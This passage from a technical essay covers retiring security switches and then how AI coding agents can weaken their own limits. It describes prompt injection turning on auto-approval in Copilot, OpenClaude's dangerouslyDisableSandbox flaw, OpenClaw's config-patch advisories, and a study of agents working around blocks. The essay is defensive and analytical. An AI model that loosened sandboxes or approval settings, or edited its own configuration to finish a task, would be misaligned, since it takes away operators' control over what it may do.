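A warning also has to be accurate. SELinux's *DEPRECATE runtime disable* tells people to change their setup if they write `0` to the kernel's file, but in the code that Moore removed, `0` did nothing and any other number disabled SELinux. A user who searched their scripts for `0` could have missed the line that disabled SELinux.

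Google moved much faster, announcing the removal of `--load-extension` on 4 April 2025, 17 days after asking for comments. The team behind Cypress, a testing tool, missed the announcement because it was in a new thread and they were following the old one. On 12 May, a Cypress employee called the schedule "really aggressive". The same day, a developer at Okta reported that tests no longer worked with Chrome 137 and asked where to find the promised guidance for Selenium, another testing tool.

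Google had reason to hurry because a longer warning period would have given attackers more time to use the switch. But Dunk later advised a company whose automation had broken to stay on Chrome 136 or move to Chrome for Testing. Staying on Chrome 136 would also mean missing later security fixes.

### Ignoring the value and deleting the code

Linux still accepts writes to the old SELinux file, but a nonzero value now only produces an error message. The line `SELINUX=disabled` in Fedora's configuration file also no longer fully disables SELinux. Moore explains that SELinux may look disabled but just has no policy loaded, and it becomes active if someone loads one.

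Developers also need to check for other ways to turn the switch back on. Splunk's rule *Windows Chrome Enable Extension Loading via Command-Line* detects when someone starts Chrome with a second setting that restores the removed one. An alias or a setting in another scope could have the same effect.

Once nothing can activate the old behaviour, developers should delete its code too. Moore's change deleted 170 lines and added 32, across 20 files. Linuxiac's *Chrome Closes Another Door on Classic uBlock Origin* reports that Chromium's developers deleted a flag for testing an older type of extension once no supported version of Chrome could run such extensions.

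Unused code is dangerous because developers keep changing the program around it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it reused a flag whose old code was still on one server, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, Knight's developers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, the function would not have stopped when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was no longer in use.

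In July 2012, Knight added code for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. The developers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. However, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The same value then had two meanings:

```
servers 1 to 7    flag = yes    the new code runs
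server 8          flag = yes    Power Peg runs and doesn't stop
```

The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Missing safeguards also contributed to the accident. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no automatic way to halt the program when it malfunctioned. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). Still, the accident would not have happened without both the old code and the reused flag. If Knight had deleted Power Peg years earlier, or given the new service its own flag, a missed server would probably have caused a much smaller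 problem.

Developers can prevent this kind of reuse by keeping a list of retired names in the program's schema and having an automated test reject any new setting that takes one of them.

### Testing old configurations

Before releasing the new version, developers should start it with configuration files from earlier versions, including some from real users, and check, for instance, that it still refuses a connection from an unknown device.

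Knight's accident is a reason to also test the new configuration on a machine that still runs the old program. Companies rarely update every machine at once, and they sometimes roll back an update that causes trouble. If the configuration file still contains a key that the new version ignores, the earlier version will start using it again. Deleting the key from the file prevents this.

### Which old keys a program can ignore

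Whether a program can safely ignore a retired key depends on what the key did. Suppose a server once had two settings for checking devices:

| Line in the old file | What the user wanted | If the new version ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| `disable_device_check = true` | No check | The check stays on, and the user may have trouble connecting |
| `require_device_check = true` | A check | There may be no check, and everything appears to work |

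The user in the top row is safe and will probably notice the change, but the user in the bottom row is exposed and has no reason to check. Claude Code's cap on subagents, which has no effect, has this problem.

A program should therefore stop with an error if it finds a retired key that used to turn on a protection it no longer provides. The error should name the replacement, if there is one. Some keys can either tighten or loosen a protection depending on their value, so the program has to compare what the user asked for with what it now enforces:

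```
for each retired key in the configuration:
    if the current protection is at least as strict as the key's value:
        continue, and warn that the key has no effect
    else:
        stop with an error
```

Suppose the new version always enforces level 1 of the four strictness levels in the earlier shell command example. A retired key set to 0 is harmless, because the user gets more protection than they asked for. If the key is set to 2, the program should stop. To make this comparison, developers have to keep a record of what each old value meant after they delete the code that acted on it.

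Stopping can also cause problems, since an automatic update could shut down a service on thousands of machines because of one obsolete configuration line. The updater can avoid this by checking the configuration first and leaving the old version running if the check fails. A warning alone is less disruptive for users, but it does little good if nobody reads it, as with Knight's 97 emails.

### The life of `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`

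OpenClaw's retired switch for skipping device authentication was safe to remove because it only ever turned a protection off. In early 2026, the browser control panel identified each device by a cryptographic key, which the operator approved in a step called pairing. The panel could create this key only over HTTPS or on the same machine as the Gateway, so people who opened it from another machine over plain HTTP couldn't pair.

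A surviving copy of OpenClaw's security page from that period, apparently from a fork, describes two ways around the problem. `allowInsecureAuth` let the panel fall back on a shared token, a secret that worked from any device. `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` turned off the device checks entirely. The audit rated both as critical, and the page told operators to leave the second off unless they were debugging and could quickly reverse the change.

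The token fallback led to a security advisory in March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-3cvx-236h-m9fj* (2026). If an operator had turned on `allowInsecureAuth` and exposed the Gateway over plain HTTP, anyone with the token could get privileged access without pairing a device. An eavesdropper on the network might be able to read the token in transit.

The advisory rates the problem as medium, at 4.9 out of 10, because an attack needed both an insecure setup and a leaked credential. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.2.21. An operator who agrees to an unencrypted connection hasn't necessarily agreed to let in unapproved devices, even if the option has "insecure" in its name.

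NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a package for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, had a build option that could set `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`. In April 2026, a contributor proposed documentation for the option in response to issue 1443, according to a copy of the proposal. The proposed page, NVIDIA's *Authentication Configuration* (2026), lists the option's default as `0`, which leaves device authentication on.

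NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, in a copy from May, also describes device authentication as on by default. But a preview edition of NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* from August says that the base image leaves authentication on when the panel is accessible only from the same machine, while the standard setup turns it off so that people can open the panel immediately. Anyone who followed the usual instructions for that edition would have had authentication off without choosing to.

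According to NVIDIA, NemoClaw records whether its own setup or the operator turned off authentication. It suppresses the audit finding if this record exists and the panel is accessible only from the same machine. Otherwise, the finding stays active.

OpenClaw's developers removed the need for the switch. The panel now creates its key with its own JavaScript, so pairing works over plain HTTP too. By October 2026, the developers described `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` as having no effect, and the command `openclaw doctor --fix` deletes it from old files. Someone on the route can still read the shared token over plain HTTP, so the developers continue to recommend HTTPS.

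The removal may take longer to reach NemoClaw's users because NVIDIA tests its audit settings against a pinned version of OpenClaw, which stays fixed until somebody changes it. If that version predates the removal, the old key still works there.

### When to keep a break-glass switch

Developers should keep a break-glass switch if the protection can fail in a way that locks out the operator and no narrower repair would work. For example, a faulty SELinux policy could stop a machine from starting properly, and an administrator can then boot with `selinux=0` to repair the policy. This was a good reason to keep that option when the kernel's support for disabling SELinux at runtime was removed.

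When people use such a switch constantly, the software usually lacks something they need every day. OpenClaw intended its switch for debugging, but NemoClaw's standard setup used it to disable device authentication for convenience. Making pairing work over HTTP addressed the everyday problem, which a stronger warning could not have done.

A break-glass switch that is kept needs a gate, a visible record of each use and an expiry time. Operators also need to practise using it. Otherwise its code can break without anyone noticing, as Power Peg's did, and the switch can fail or do something unexpected in an emergency.

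If developers can't set a removal date, they can name the condition that would make an exception unnecessary. NVIDIA does this for the audit exceptions covering local panels. It can remove them once OpenClaw's audit recognises intentional local HTTP by itself, or once NemoClaw sets up HTTPS with a local certificate by default.

### Keep, gate or remove

| Situation | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
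| The protection now works in the cases that once required the switch | Remove the switch and delete the key from old files | OpenClaw's `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` |
| The switch weakens other protections even when nobody uses it | Remove it, after a long warning if attackers aren't already exploiting it | SELinux's runtime disable |
| Attackers often use it, and most legitimate users have an alternative | Remove it from the ordinary version and keep it in a separate build | Chrome's `--load-extension` |
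| Some users need it, but an attacker who takes over a central server could misuse it | Gate it so that only someone with access to the machine itself can turn it on | LogScale Collector's `allowRemoteCMD` |
| The operator needs it when the protection itself fails | Keep it as a gated break-glass switch | Linux's `selinux=0` |
| Users have varied needs, and the developer can't tell which are legitimate | Keep it off by default, and document the risk and the safer alternatives | curl's `--insecure` |
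| Nobody knows who uses it or why | Gate it and warn people who use it, then decide once their reasons are clear | An old switch with no owner |

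## What changes when an AI model can set the configuration

The decisions in that table assume that a person turns the switch on. In an agent runtime, the model may be able to turn it on too, and some gates designed for people then stop working. For example, requiring an administrator to log in adds little protection if the model runs in a session where an administrator has already logged in.

### Four routes to a weaker setting

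A model can weaken a protection in four ways:

- It can set a parameter in its own tool call. A tool accepts inputs, such as the text of a command, and one of those inputs may be a switch. The change lasts for that call.
- It can use a tool made for editing configuration, such as the one OpenClaw provides for its Gateway. The change lasts until somebody reverses it.
- It can write to a settings file with the same tool it uses to edit source code. This change also lasts, and the agent runtime may apply it to the current session.
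- It can start another program with weaker settings, for example by running curl with `--insecure`. The setting lasts until that program exits.

Blocking one way to change a setting can leave others open. For example, if the configuration tool refuses a dangerous value, the model may still be able to write that value directly into the configuration file.

Where a setting is logged also depends on how the model sets it. Monitoring software like Elastic's can record a curl command with its flags, but a tool-call parameter may appear only in the agent runtime's own log.

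### Three reasons a model might do it

The first possible cause is prompt injection. GitHub tested for this in the agent mode of its coding assistant, Copilot, in Microsoft's VS Code editor. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, the editor labels system instructions, the user's request and tool output separately, but the service behind it combines them into one text, so the model has to infer which parts are instructions.

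In tests from 2025, text planted in bug reports misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, though the models often ignored it at first. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but the tester could still trick it reliably. Newer models have replaced all three, so these results are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

Even without an attacker, a model can mistakenly loosen a setting while trying to finish a blocked task. Suppose a user asks it to get a project's tests working, and the tests fail because the sandbox blocks writes to `/tmp/build`. Turning off the sandbox would remove the error, and the model may do so because it treats a limit the operator chose as a fault to fix.

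The third cause is an ambiguous request from the operator. "Stop asking me about the tests" could mean that the model should allow one test command, allow every command in the project, or turn off approval prompts. A model that picks the broadest meaning is following an instruction, but it may allow more than the operator intended.

All three causes can put the same line in the same file, so an investigator needs a record of the session to tell them apart. The remedies also differ:

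| Cause | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Keeping text from strangers out of sessions that can change settings |
| A blocked task | An error message that identifies the limit as deliberate and names a narrower way to do the job |
| An ambiguous request | Showing the operator the exact change before it takes effect |

An operator who isn't sure which of the three causes to expect can put the setting where the model can't change it, which helps with all of them.

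### Asking to leave Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code has a tool-call parameter that can make a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly so that Claude could work with fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, users get a notification if Claude tries to access something outside the sandbox and can choose whether to allow it.

Some commands can't work inside the sandbox, for instance because they need a server that the user hasn't allowed. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes what happens next:

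1. The command fails because of a sandbox restriction.
2. Claude analyses the failure and may propose the command again with the parameter `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`.
3. Claude Code sends the new proposal through its normal permission checks, which ask the user unless a rule already covers the command.
4. If the proposal passes, that command runs outside the sandbox.

Anthropic presents this exit as an alternative to abandoning the task or making the user turn the sandbox off. The argument is reasonable, because exempting one command exposes much less than running a whole session without a sandbox.

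An operator can remove the exit by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. Claude Code then ignores the parameter. Every command has to run in the sandbox unless it appears in `excludedCommands`, a list of commands that always run outside. To impose this on a whole company, an administrator can deploy these managed settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
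    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The `failIfUnavailable` setting changes an unsafe default. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code refuses to start.

Even with these settings, a developer can still add exceptions, because Claude Code merges the `excludedCommands` lists from every scope and, as of June 2026, administrators had no way to restrict the list to managed entries. If the model can write to the developer's settings file, it can add exceptions too, so an operator who blocks the parameter also needs to protect the file.

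Often nobody needs to leave the sandbox at all. In the example of the failing tests, the user has at least four options:

| Response to the blocked write | What can write beyond the project folder |
|---|---|
| Add `/tmp/build` to the folders that sandboxed commands can write to | All sandboxed commands, but only to `/tmp/build` |
| Run the tests once outside the sandbox | One command, anywhere the user's account can write |
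| Add the test command to `excludedCommands` | That command, anywhere the user's account can write, every time it runs |
| Turn off the sandbox | Every command, anywhere the user's account can write |

Anthropic recommends allowing access to the specific folder rather than excluding a tool from the sandbox. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* gives similar advice for Copilot's sandbox. The retry parameter doesn't lead the model to this option, because it can only remove the entire sandbox boundary for a command. The model would have to suggest the narrower change itself, or the user would have to think of it when the prompt appears.

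### When the model's request was enough

OpenClaude, another coding agent, had a parameter with the same name but no effective gate. OpenClaude is an open-source product from the developer Gitlawb, separate from Claude Code, and works with models from several providers.

According to the CVE Program's *OpenClaude* (2026), which describes CVE-2026-42074, OpenClaude versions before 0.5.1 let the model set `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` when running a command, even though OpenClaude's own threat model classed the model as untrusted. Because `allowUnsandboxedCommands` was `true` by default, a model under prompt injection could run any command outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine.

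In simplified form, the two programs used these rules:

```
OpenClaude before 0.5.1
    leave the sandbox if   the model requests it
                     and   the operator's setting permits it

Claude Code
    leave the sandbox if   the model requests it
                     and   the operator's setting permits it
                     and   the permission check passes
```

The operator's setting permits the exit by default in both programs, so for anyone who hadn't changed it, OpenClaude's rule depended only on the model's request.

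The record rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The score is for an attack that needs no action from the user, which suggests that no approval prompt blocked it. CISA's assessment in the same record lists a proof of concept but no active exploitation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), an advisory from 12 May, gives the same cause. Gitlawb fixed the flaw in version 0.5.1, but neither the record nor GitLab's summary explains how.

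OpenClaude's mistake was to treat a model's request for an exception as permission. Letting a model ask isn't a vulnerability in itself. The operator's setting didn't help much because it was permissive by default, and someone had to learn about it and change it.

### When another setting approves everything

Claude Code's extra condition protects the user only if the permission check can fail. If another setting makes it pass every time, Claude Code's rule also comes down to the model's request. What `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` can do therefore depends on how the program handles approvals:

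| Claude Code's configuration | Who decides whether the command leaves the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, with no rule for the command | The user |
| A saved rule that allows the command | Whoever saved the rule, perhaps months earlier |
| Auto mode | A classifier |
| Started with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | The model |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false` | The operator, in advance |

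The second row is an inference from Anthropic's description. Anthropic says that retrying a command outside the sandbox requires the user's approval, but also that the normal permission checks ask for approval only when the rules don't already allow the command. Those checks examine the command's text, so someone who permanently allowed a test command while it ran in the sandbox may also have allowed it outside, without realising there was a difference.

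The fourth row is the most dangerous because each decision removes the protection that the other relies on. A user might skip the prompts because they expect the sandbox to contain any damage, and leave the sandbox exit available because they expect a prompt before Claude uses it.

Claude Code has a safer way to reduce prompts, called auto-allow, which approves shell commands because they run inside the sandbox. Commands that run outside it still go through the normal permission checks. A few protections apply even inside the sandbox, including rules that forbid an action and a prompt before deleting critical system folders.

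OpenClaude's version of auto-allow had a flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35570*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the permission check returned "allow" as soon as it found auto-allow on and no rule against the command. It skipped the later check on file paths, so commands could get around the directory restrictions. Users who thought they had only reduced the number of prompts had also turned off the path check. Version 0.5.1 fixed this flaw too.

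### Writing the approval setting into a file

In GitHub Copilot, a model could turn on automatic approval by editing a settings file. GitHub explains that Copilot's editing tool saved each change to disk before asking the user to keep or undo it. Because VS Code reloads some settings files whenever they change, a new setting could take effect before the user could review it.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported that prompt injection could make the model turn on automatic approval of later tool calls by adding a setting to the project's settings file. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported a similar flaw. In GitHub's tests, an edited settings file changed the command that started a tool server, and VS Code ran the new command immediately.

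Rehberger's report is among the references for CVE-2025-53773. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 (high severity). It lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected, with a fix in 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, the editor GitHub wrote about, so someone who reads only the CVE record might conclude that VS Code was never at risk.

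VS Code's developers responded by stopping the agent from editing files outside the open project. The agent could still edit any settings files inside the project. Since the August 2025 release, agent mode has also asked for confirmation before changing certain sensitive files, according to GitHub (2025).

The CVE record lists the Copilot flaw as command injection, and OpenClaude's sandbox flaw is classed as missing authentication and improper access control. Neither is labeled as a configuration problem, so a search by category would miss many cases in which models changed their own limits. Counting those cases would require reading the individual reports.

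MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this kind of change as technique AML.T0081. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* defines it as adversaries modifying an agent's configuration files so that the change outlasts a single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. They might alter the agent's standing instructions, replace its sources of knowledge, redirect its tools to a malicious service, or disable a security control, such as one that requires human oversight before a harmful action.

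The Copilot flaw fits this definition well, but OpenClaude's sandbox exit doesn't, because a tool-call parameter doesn't change a file. A model that loosens a setting to finish a blocked task doesn't fit either, because there is no adversary. A company that uses ATLAS as a checklist needs to add the last two cases itself.

### Starting another program

Approval prompts and sandboxes differ in how they apply to a second program. If a model uses one agent runtime to start another with its prompts turned off, the first runtime may prompt the user to approve the command that starts the second. After that, the second runtime's own settings determine which of its tool calls need approval, so one approval from the user can allow hundreds of calls.

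A sandbox is harder to escape by starting a second agent with different settings. In Claude Code, the operating system applies the sandbox to each command and every process that the command starts. A second agent started by a command therefore can't write to a forbidden folder, whatever its settings, unless that command was on the sandbox's list of exclusions.

But a sandbox can't restore a check that a program inside it skips. If a sandboxed command runs curl with `--insecure` and connects to a permitted domain, curl accepts a forged certificate just as it would outside the sandbox.

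A company's policy may not apply when work moves to another program either. VS Code can run Claude and Codex as well as Copilot, but Microsoft says the other two can't enforce Copilot's enterprise controls. VS Code therefore disables Claude and Codex where those controls apply, unless an administrator permits them. Microsoft also tells users to contact the administrator about a locked setting rather than switch agents to get around it. When a model chooses the tool, the block is more dependable than this advice, which works only if the model has read it and follows it.

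### Why safeguards built for people weaken

Developers put words such as "dangerously" in a flag's name to make people hesitate. Training may make a model cautious about such words too, but the name doesn't prevent the model from using the flag. OpenClaude's parameter had "dangerously" in its name, and the model could still set it. Microsoft makes the same point about written instructions, which guide a model but "aren't an enforcement boundary".

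The word can still alert a person who reads an approval prompt, and security staff can search for it in logs. Both uses depend on someone other than the model noticing it.

Documentation can also help a model turn off the operator's protections. A frustrated person has to look up which switch removes an obstacle, but a model may already have that information, because the runtime sends it a description of each tool's inputs. In OpenClaude, that description included the sandbox switch. Models have probably also learned from public code like the many thousands of examples Stenberg found that disable certificate checks, which could make the unsafe fix seem normal.

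Removing the switch from the manual wouldn't solve this, since a model can search the source code for it, as an attacker can. A manual entry that names a safer alternative might help more, because it gives the model another way to finish the task.

A saved change also remains after the session ends, though people tend to think of permission as lasting only for the job at hand. Microsoft warns that an approval saved for a session can still apply when someone closes the window and later resumes that session. A change to a settings file can last much longer. By the time it causes trouble, the user may have forgotten it, and a new session may not have access to the conversation in which the model made it.

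Approval prompts depend on requests arriving slowly enough for a person to read them. A model can try one approach after another without tiring, so the person answering may become careless and be tempted to turn on automatic approval.

### How agents behave when a limit blocks them

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how persistent current agents are. It tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent program, including GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex and Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code. Each combination attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three security policies. The strictest policy blocked most internet addresses, made the system folders read-only and removed administrator rights.

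Seven tasks were impossible under that policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82, the runs ended like this:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The restrictions lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points but hardly changed how often agents gave up. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, about a third, hit at least one block. Those that hit the network limit had an average of 10.5 network refusals. If each refusal had been an approval prompt, the user would have had to answer about ten in one task.

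On two of the tasks, the median cost per run roughly tripled for GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex. Building workarounds, such as assembling tools from source code when the usual download was unavailable, accounted for 97% of the increase. These workarounds stayed within the policy, and in an ordinary company they might be exactly what the user wants, apart from the added cost.

The study therefore supports the idea that a blocked agent will usually keep looking for another way, but it doesn't measure how often that way is a change to a security setting. The operating system enforced the limits through a network proxy that the agent couldn't reconfigure, so editing the agent program's own settings wouldn't have lifted them. The agents also weren't told about the policy. They saw only a failed connection or a read-only folder, which could equally have been an ordinary fault.

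The figures are also limited to one set of tasks, with three attempts per task and policy. Each figure describes a model together with its agent program, so it can't be assumed to hold for the same model in a different program. Without restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 71.9% in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build.

Researchers could measure how often models loosen settings by blocking a task and leaving a documented switch that lifts the block within the agent's reach. In some runs they would tell the agent that the operator had set the limit deliberately, and in others they would not. A large difference in how often the agent used the switch would suggest that many changes are mistakes that a clearer error message could prevent. A third group of runs, with a planted instruction to use the switch, would separately measure susceptibility to prompt injection.

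### The case for letting models change settings

Configuration is hard for people, and models could take over some of the work. Many users in Xu and colleagues' study couldn't find the right setting or work out how to set it. A model can read the whole manual before changing anything, so it might avoid traps such as `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0`.

Models could be especially useful for repairs. If a typo in a settings file stops a server from starting, a model could compare the file with the last working version and correct the line. It could also make safe repairs that people skip because they take longer, such as installing a company's certificate authority in several programs. The tedium of that task is one reason people turn off certificate verification.

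Letting people ask for a change in ordinary language would also make software more accessible. Claude Code has a setting for how long a screen reader has to speak the first line, but someone who relies on a screen reader may struggle to find it in a table of several hundred variables. Someone who can't type easily could dictate the request. An operator who blocked the model from changing any configuration would take this help away from the people who need it most.

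The protections also lowered success rates in *Permission Denied*. If a strict policy makes an agent fail at legitimate work, users have a reason to look for a way around it.

None of this shows that models make fewer configuration errors than people. A model can misjudge which setting takes precedence or rely on an outdated manual, and it can repeat the mistake on many machines before anyone notices. The benefits are easiest to get from the large majority of settings that don't affect security, where a wrong value is usually a nuisance.

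The rule that lower scopes can tighten a limit but never loosen it could also apply to models that set security-relevant flags. The model could turn a protection on by itself but would need the operator's agreement to turn one off. It could help with that decision by finding the right flag and explaining what it does. The operator should read the proposed change as well as the explanation, as Microsoft advises for all tool calls, because a model that has misunderstood a setting will probably describe it wrongly too.

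## How OpenClaw restricted its agent's power to change configuration

OpenClaw is an assistant that people reach through chat services, and it can carry out their tasks on another machine. In OpenClaw's own example, a user sends a task from a phone and gets the result back in the chat. That user may be away from the machine when a setting needs changing, so it's convenient if the agent can change it.

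The agent could change OpenClaw's configuration with the `gateway` tool. The tool's `config.patch` action changed part of the configuration, and `config.apply` replaced all of it. Both saved to the configuration file, so the changes survived a restart. OpenClaw made the tool available only to the owner, so strangers who messaged the agent couldn't use it. A stranger could still reach it through prompt injection, for example by putting instructions in an email that the owner asked the agent to read.

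### Three advisories in about a month

Before version 2026.3.28, an agent could use `config.patch` to silently turn off the approval prompts for its own commands, according to *OpenClaw* (2026), a 3 April entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

In April, OpenClaw used a denylist to protect some settings. According to the security company Miggo, a function checked each proposed change against the list, and the model could change any setting that wasn't on it. The developers kept adding to the list, and Claw Times reports that version 2026.4.14 began refusing attempts to enable keys such as `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`.

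The list still had large gaps. An advisory of 25 April, also titled GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), names several operator settings that it didn't cover:

- the sandbox policy and the protections for files
- the Gateway's authentication and encryption
- which plugins are on, and which outside tool servers the agent uses
- where hooks send their data
- the rules that stop the agent from being tricked into contacting private network addresses

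Version 2026.4.20 extended the denylist to these settings. It also covered two other ways of changing a protected setting that a denylist can miss. The first is an override for a single agent. In OpenClaw's current configuration, for example, `agents.defaults.sandbox` applies to all agents, but an entry for a single agent can override it, and a denylist that names only the general setting doesn't block the override. The second is a change that edits one entry in a list containing the setting instead of replacing the whole list.

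On 5 May, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) reported that the hand-maintained denylist had not kept up with the growing configuration schema. A model could still change settings that affected how commands ran, where credentials and telemetry went, and what the operator's policies allowed.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent could change only a few settings for prompts and models, plus "mention gating", which determines whether the agent responds in a group chat only when mentioned. The tool rejected every other change without sending it to the Gateway.

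VulnCheck, a company that publishes vulnerability records, scored all three flaws:

| Fixed in version | What a model could change before the fix | VulnCheck's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.28 | Approval prompts for commands | 8.7 |
| 2026.4.20 | The sandbox policy, authentication and other operator settings | 6.0 |
| 2026.4.23 | Sensitive settings missing from the denylist | 7.7 |

The GitHub advisories differ on how much it matters that only the owner could use the tool. The April advisory rates its flaw as medium and notes that an outsider couldn't use it to take over the Gateway. The May advisory keeps a high rating because the model "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model, and the check was the barrier between the model and the operator's settings. The May reasoning is more convincing. The check existed to stop a misled model, so it had to work in a tool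 that only the owner could use.

Neither advisory reports that anyone exploited these flaws. CISA's assessments list exploitation as "none" in all three of VulnCheck's records: *Agentic Consent Bypass via config.patch* (2026), *Gateway Config Mutation Guard Bypass via Agent Tool Access* (2026) and *Unsafe Config Mutation via Gateway Tool Denylist Bypass* (2026). CISA made each assessment within a day of the record's publication, so it wouldn't reflect later attacks. An attack could also be hard to recognise from the configuration file alone.

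### Why the denylist decayed

A denylist gets weaker whenever developers add a sensitive setting and forget to list it. Suppose each release adds 10 configuration keys, 20% of them sensitive, and nobody updates the list for 12 releases:

```
new keys          12 × 10    = 120
sensitive keys    120 × 0.20 = 24
harmless keys     120 − 24   = 96
```

The result depends on which kind of list the program uses:

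| List | New sensitive keys the model can change | New harmless keys the model can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist | 24 | 0 |
| Allowlist | 0 | 96 |

The allowlist is safer but less useful, because the agent can't change the 96 harmless keys until someone reviews them. A user who finds that an allowlist blocks a harmless setting may ask the developers to permit it, but nobody is likely to complain that a denylist lets the agent change a sensitive one.

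Unlike a denylist, an allowlist blocks the keys nobody has reviewed, but it doesn't protect against a reviewer's bad judgement. If someone reviewed all 120 keys and mistook one in ten of the sensitive ones for harmless, either type of list would expose two or three of them.

The longer denylist was probably already incomplete when OpenClaw's developers released it, so the schema's growth wasn't the only problem. OpenClaw's version numbers follow the calendar, so the allowlist seems to have come only three days after that denylist, and the schema can't have grown much in that time. VulnCheck credits the same person, zsx, with reporting both flaws.

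An allowlist can also become less protective over time if its entries are broad. If an entry permits a whole group of settings, the model can change any key that developers later add to that group. OpenClaw's advisory describes the permitted settings as narrow, which would reduce this risk.

Changing even a narrow setting may be harmful. Turning off mention gating makes the agent respond to group messages not addressed to it, which gives strangers more chances to mislead it. A change to a prompt could preserve an attacker's instructions for later sessions. The advisory doesn't list the exact keys, so it's hard to say how much a model could have done by changing them.

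### Removing the write action

By September 2026, OpenClaw's developers had removed the `gateway` tool's power to write configuration altogether. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the tool could look up settings and start an update that the owner had requested. It was still available only to the owner, because reading the configuration can reveal secrets. The document's 26 October edition adds actions for restarting the Gateway and deleting old recovery copies, but no write action.

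This solves the problem of maintaining a list for that tool. A new sensitive key can't become writable through a tool that doesn't write.

The underlying `config.patch` and `config.apply` calls still exist for the operator's own programs. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes some checks on them. If a configuration file already exists, the caller must send a hash of the version it read, so a program can't overwrite newer changes by accident. With `config.patch`, a caller removing entries from a list must also name that list, which prevents a program that read only part of an allowlist from deleting the rest. These checks catch mistakes, but an attacker with permission to make the calls could easily satisfy them.

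### Asking for a change instead

Owners still wanted to change settings from a chat, so OpenClaw's developers gave agents a delegation tool called `openclaw`. It passes a request to a separate system agent, which can act only through typed operations. Each typed operation makes one kind of change with defined inputs, such as setting one key or installing one plugin, so the program can check it more easily than a free-form edit to a file.

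OpenClaw's documentation of 27 November describes how a request proceeds:

1. The ordinary agent asks for a change through the `openclaw` tool.
2. The system agent's model turns the request into a typed operation.
3. OpenClaw checks the permissions of the run that made the request. A run is one stretch of an agent's work.
4. If those permissions require approval, a person sees the proposed change and can allow it once or deny it.
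5. OpenClaw checks that the run is still active and still has permission, then validates the change and saves it.

Most of the security comes from the third and fourth steps. Typed operations don't restrict much by themselves because one of them can set almost any key. Also, a model chooses the operation, and it might misinterpret the request or repeat an injected one.

The person has to approve with a button or a specific command. Replying "yes" in the chat doesn't count, so the agent can't pass off some other remark as consent. A request expires after 10 minutes without a decision, and stopping the run cancels it. In both cases, the setting doesn't change.

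The approval covers the exact proposal, but the person still has to understand it. For example, someone reading `tools.exec.security="full"` on a phone could easily mistake it for an increase in security and approve it.

### When nobody has to approve

The rules for delegated changes loosened during the autumn. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from 30 August, every change an ordinary agent requested needed approval in the operator's own interface. The system agent also refused to set some keys, including those for stored secrets, environment variables and the default model. This was another denylist, but changing a new sensitive key missing from it would still have needed a person's approval.

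By the September edition, restricted runs still needed approval to change configuration, but runs with Full Access could make permitted changes without a prompt. The November documentation doesn't mention the August list of refused keys or explain whether the restriction still applies.

Full Access is the least restrictive of the four modes described in OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. It gives an agent unrestricted access to files and lets it run commands without a reviewer. Selecting it requires administrator permission. However, if nobody has chosen a mode, OpenClaw can infer Full Access from other settings, so an operator may have automatic approval without having asked for it.

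There is a reasonable case for skipping the approval prompt, because an agent that can edit any file and run any command can probably change the configuration without the delegation tool. Requiring approval for that tool would annoy the owner and do little to stop a misled model. The typed operation at least validates and records the change.

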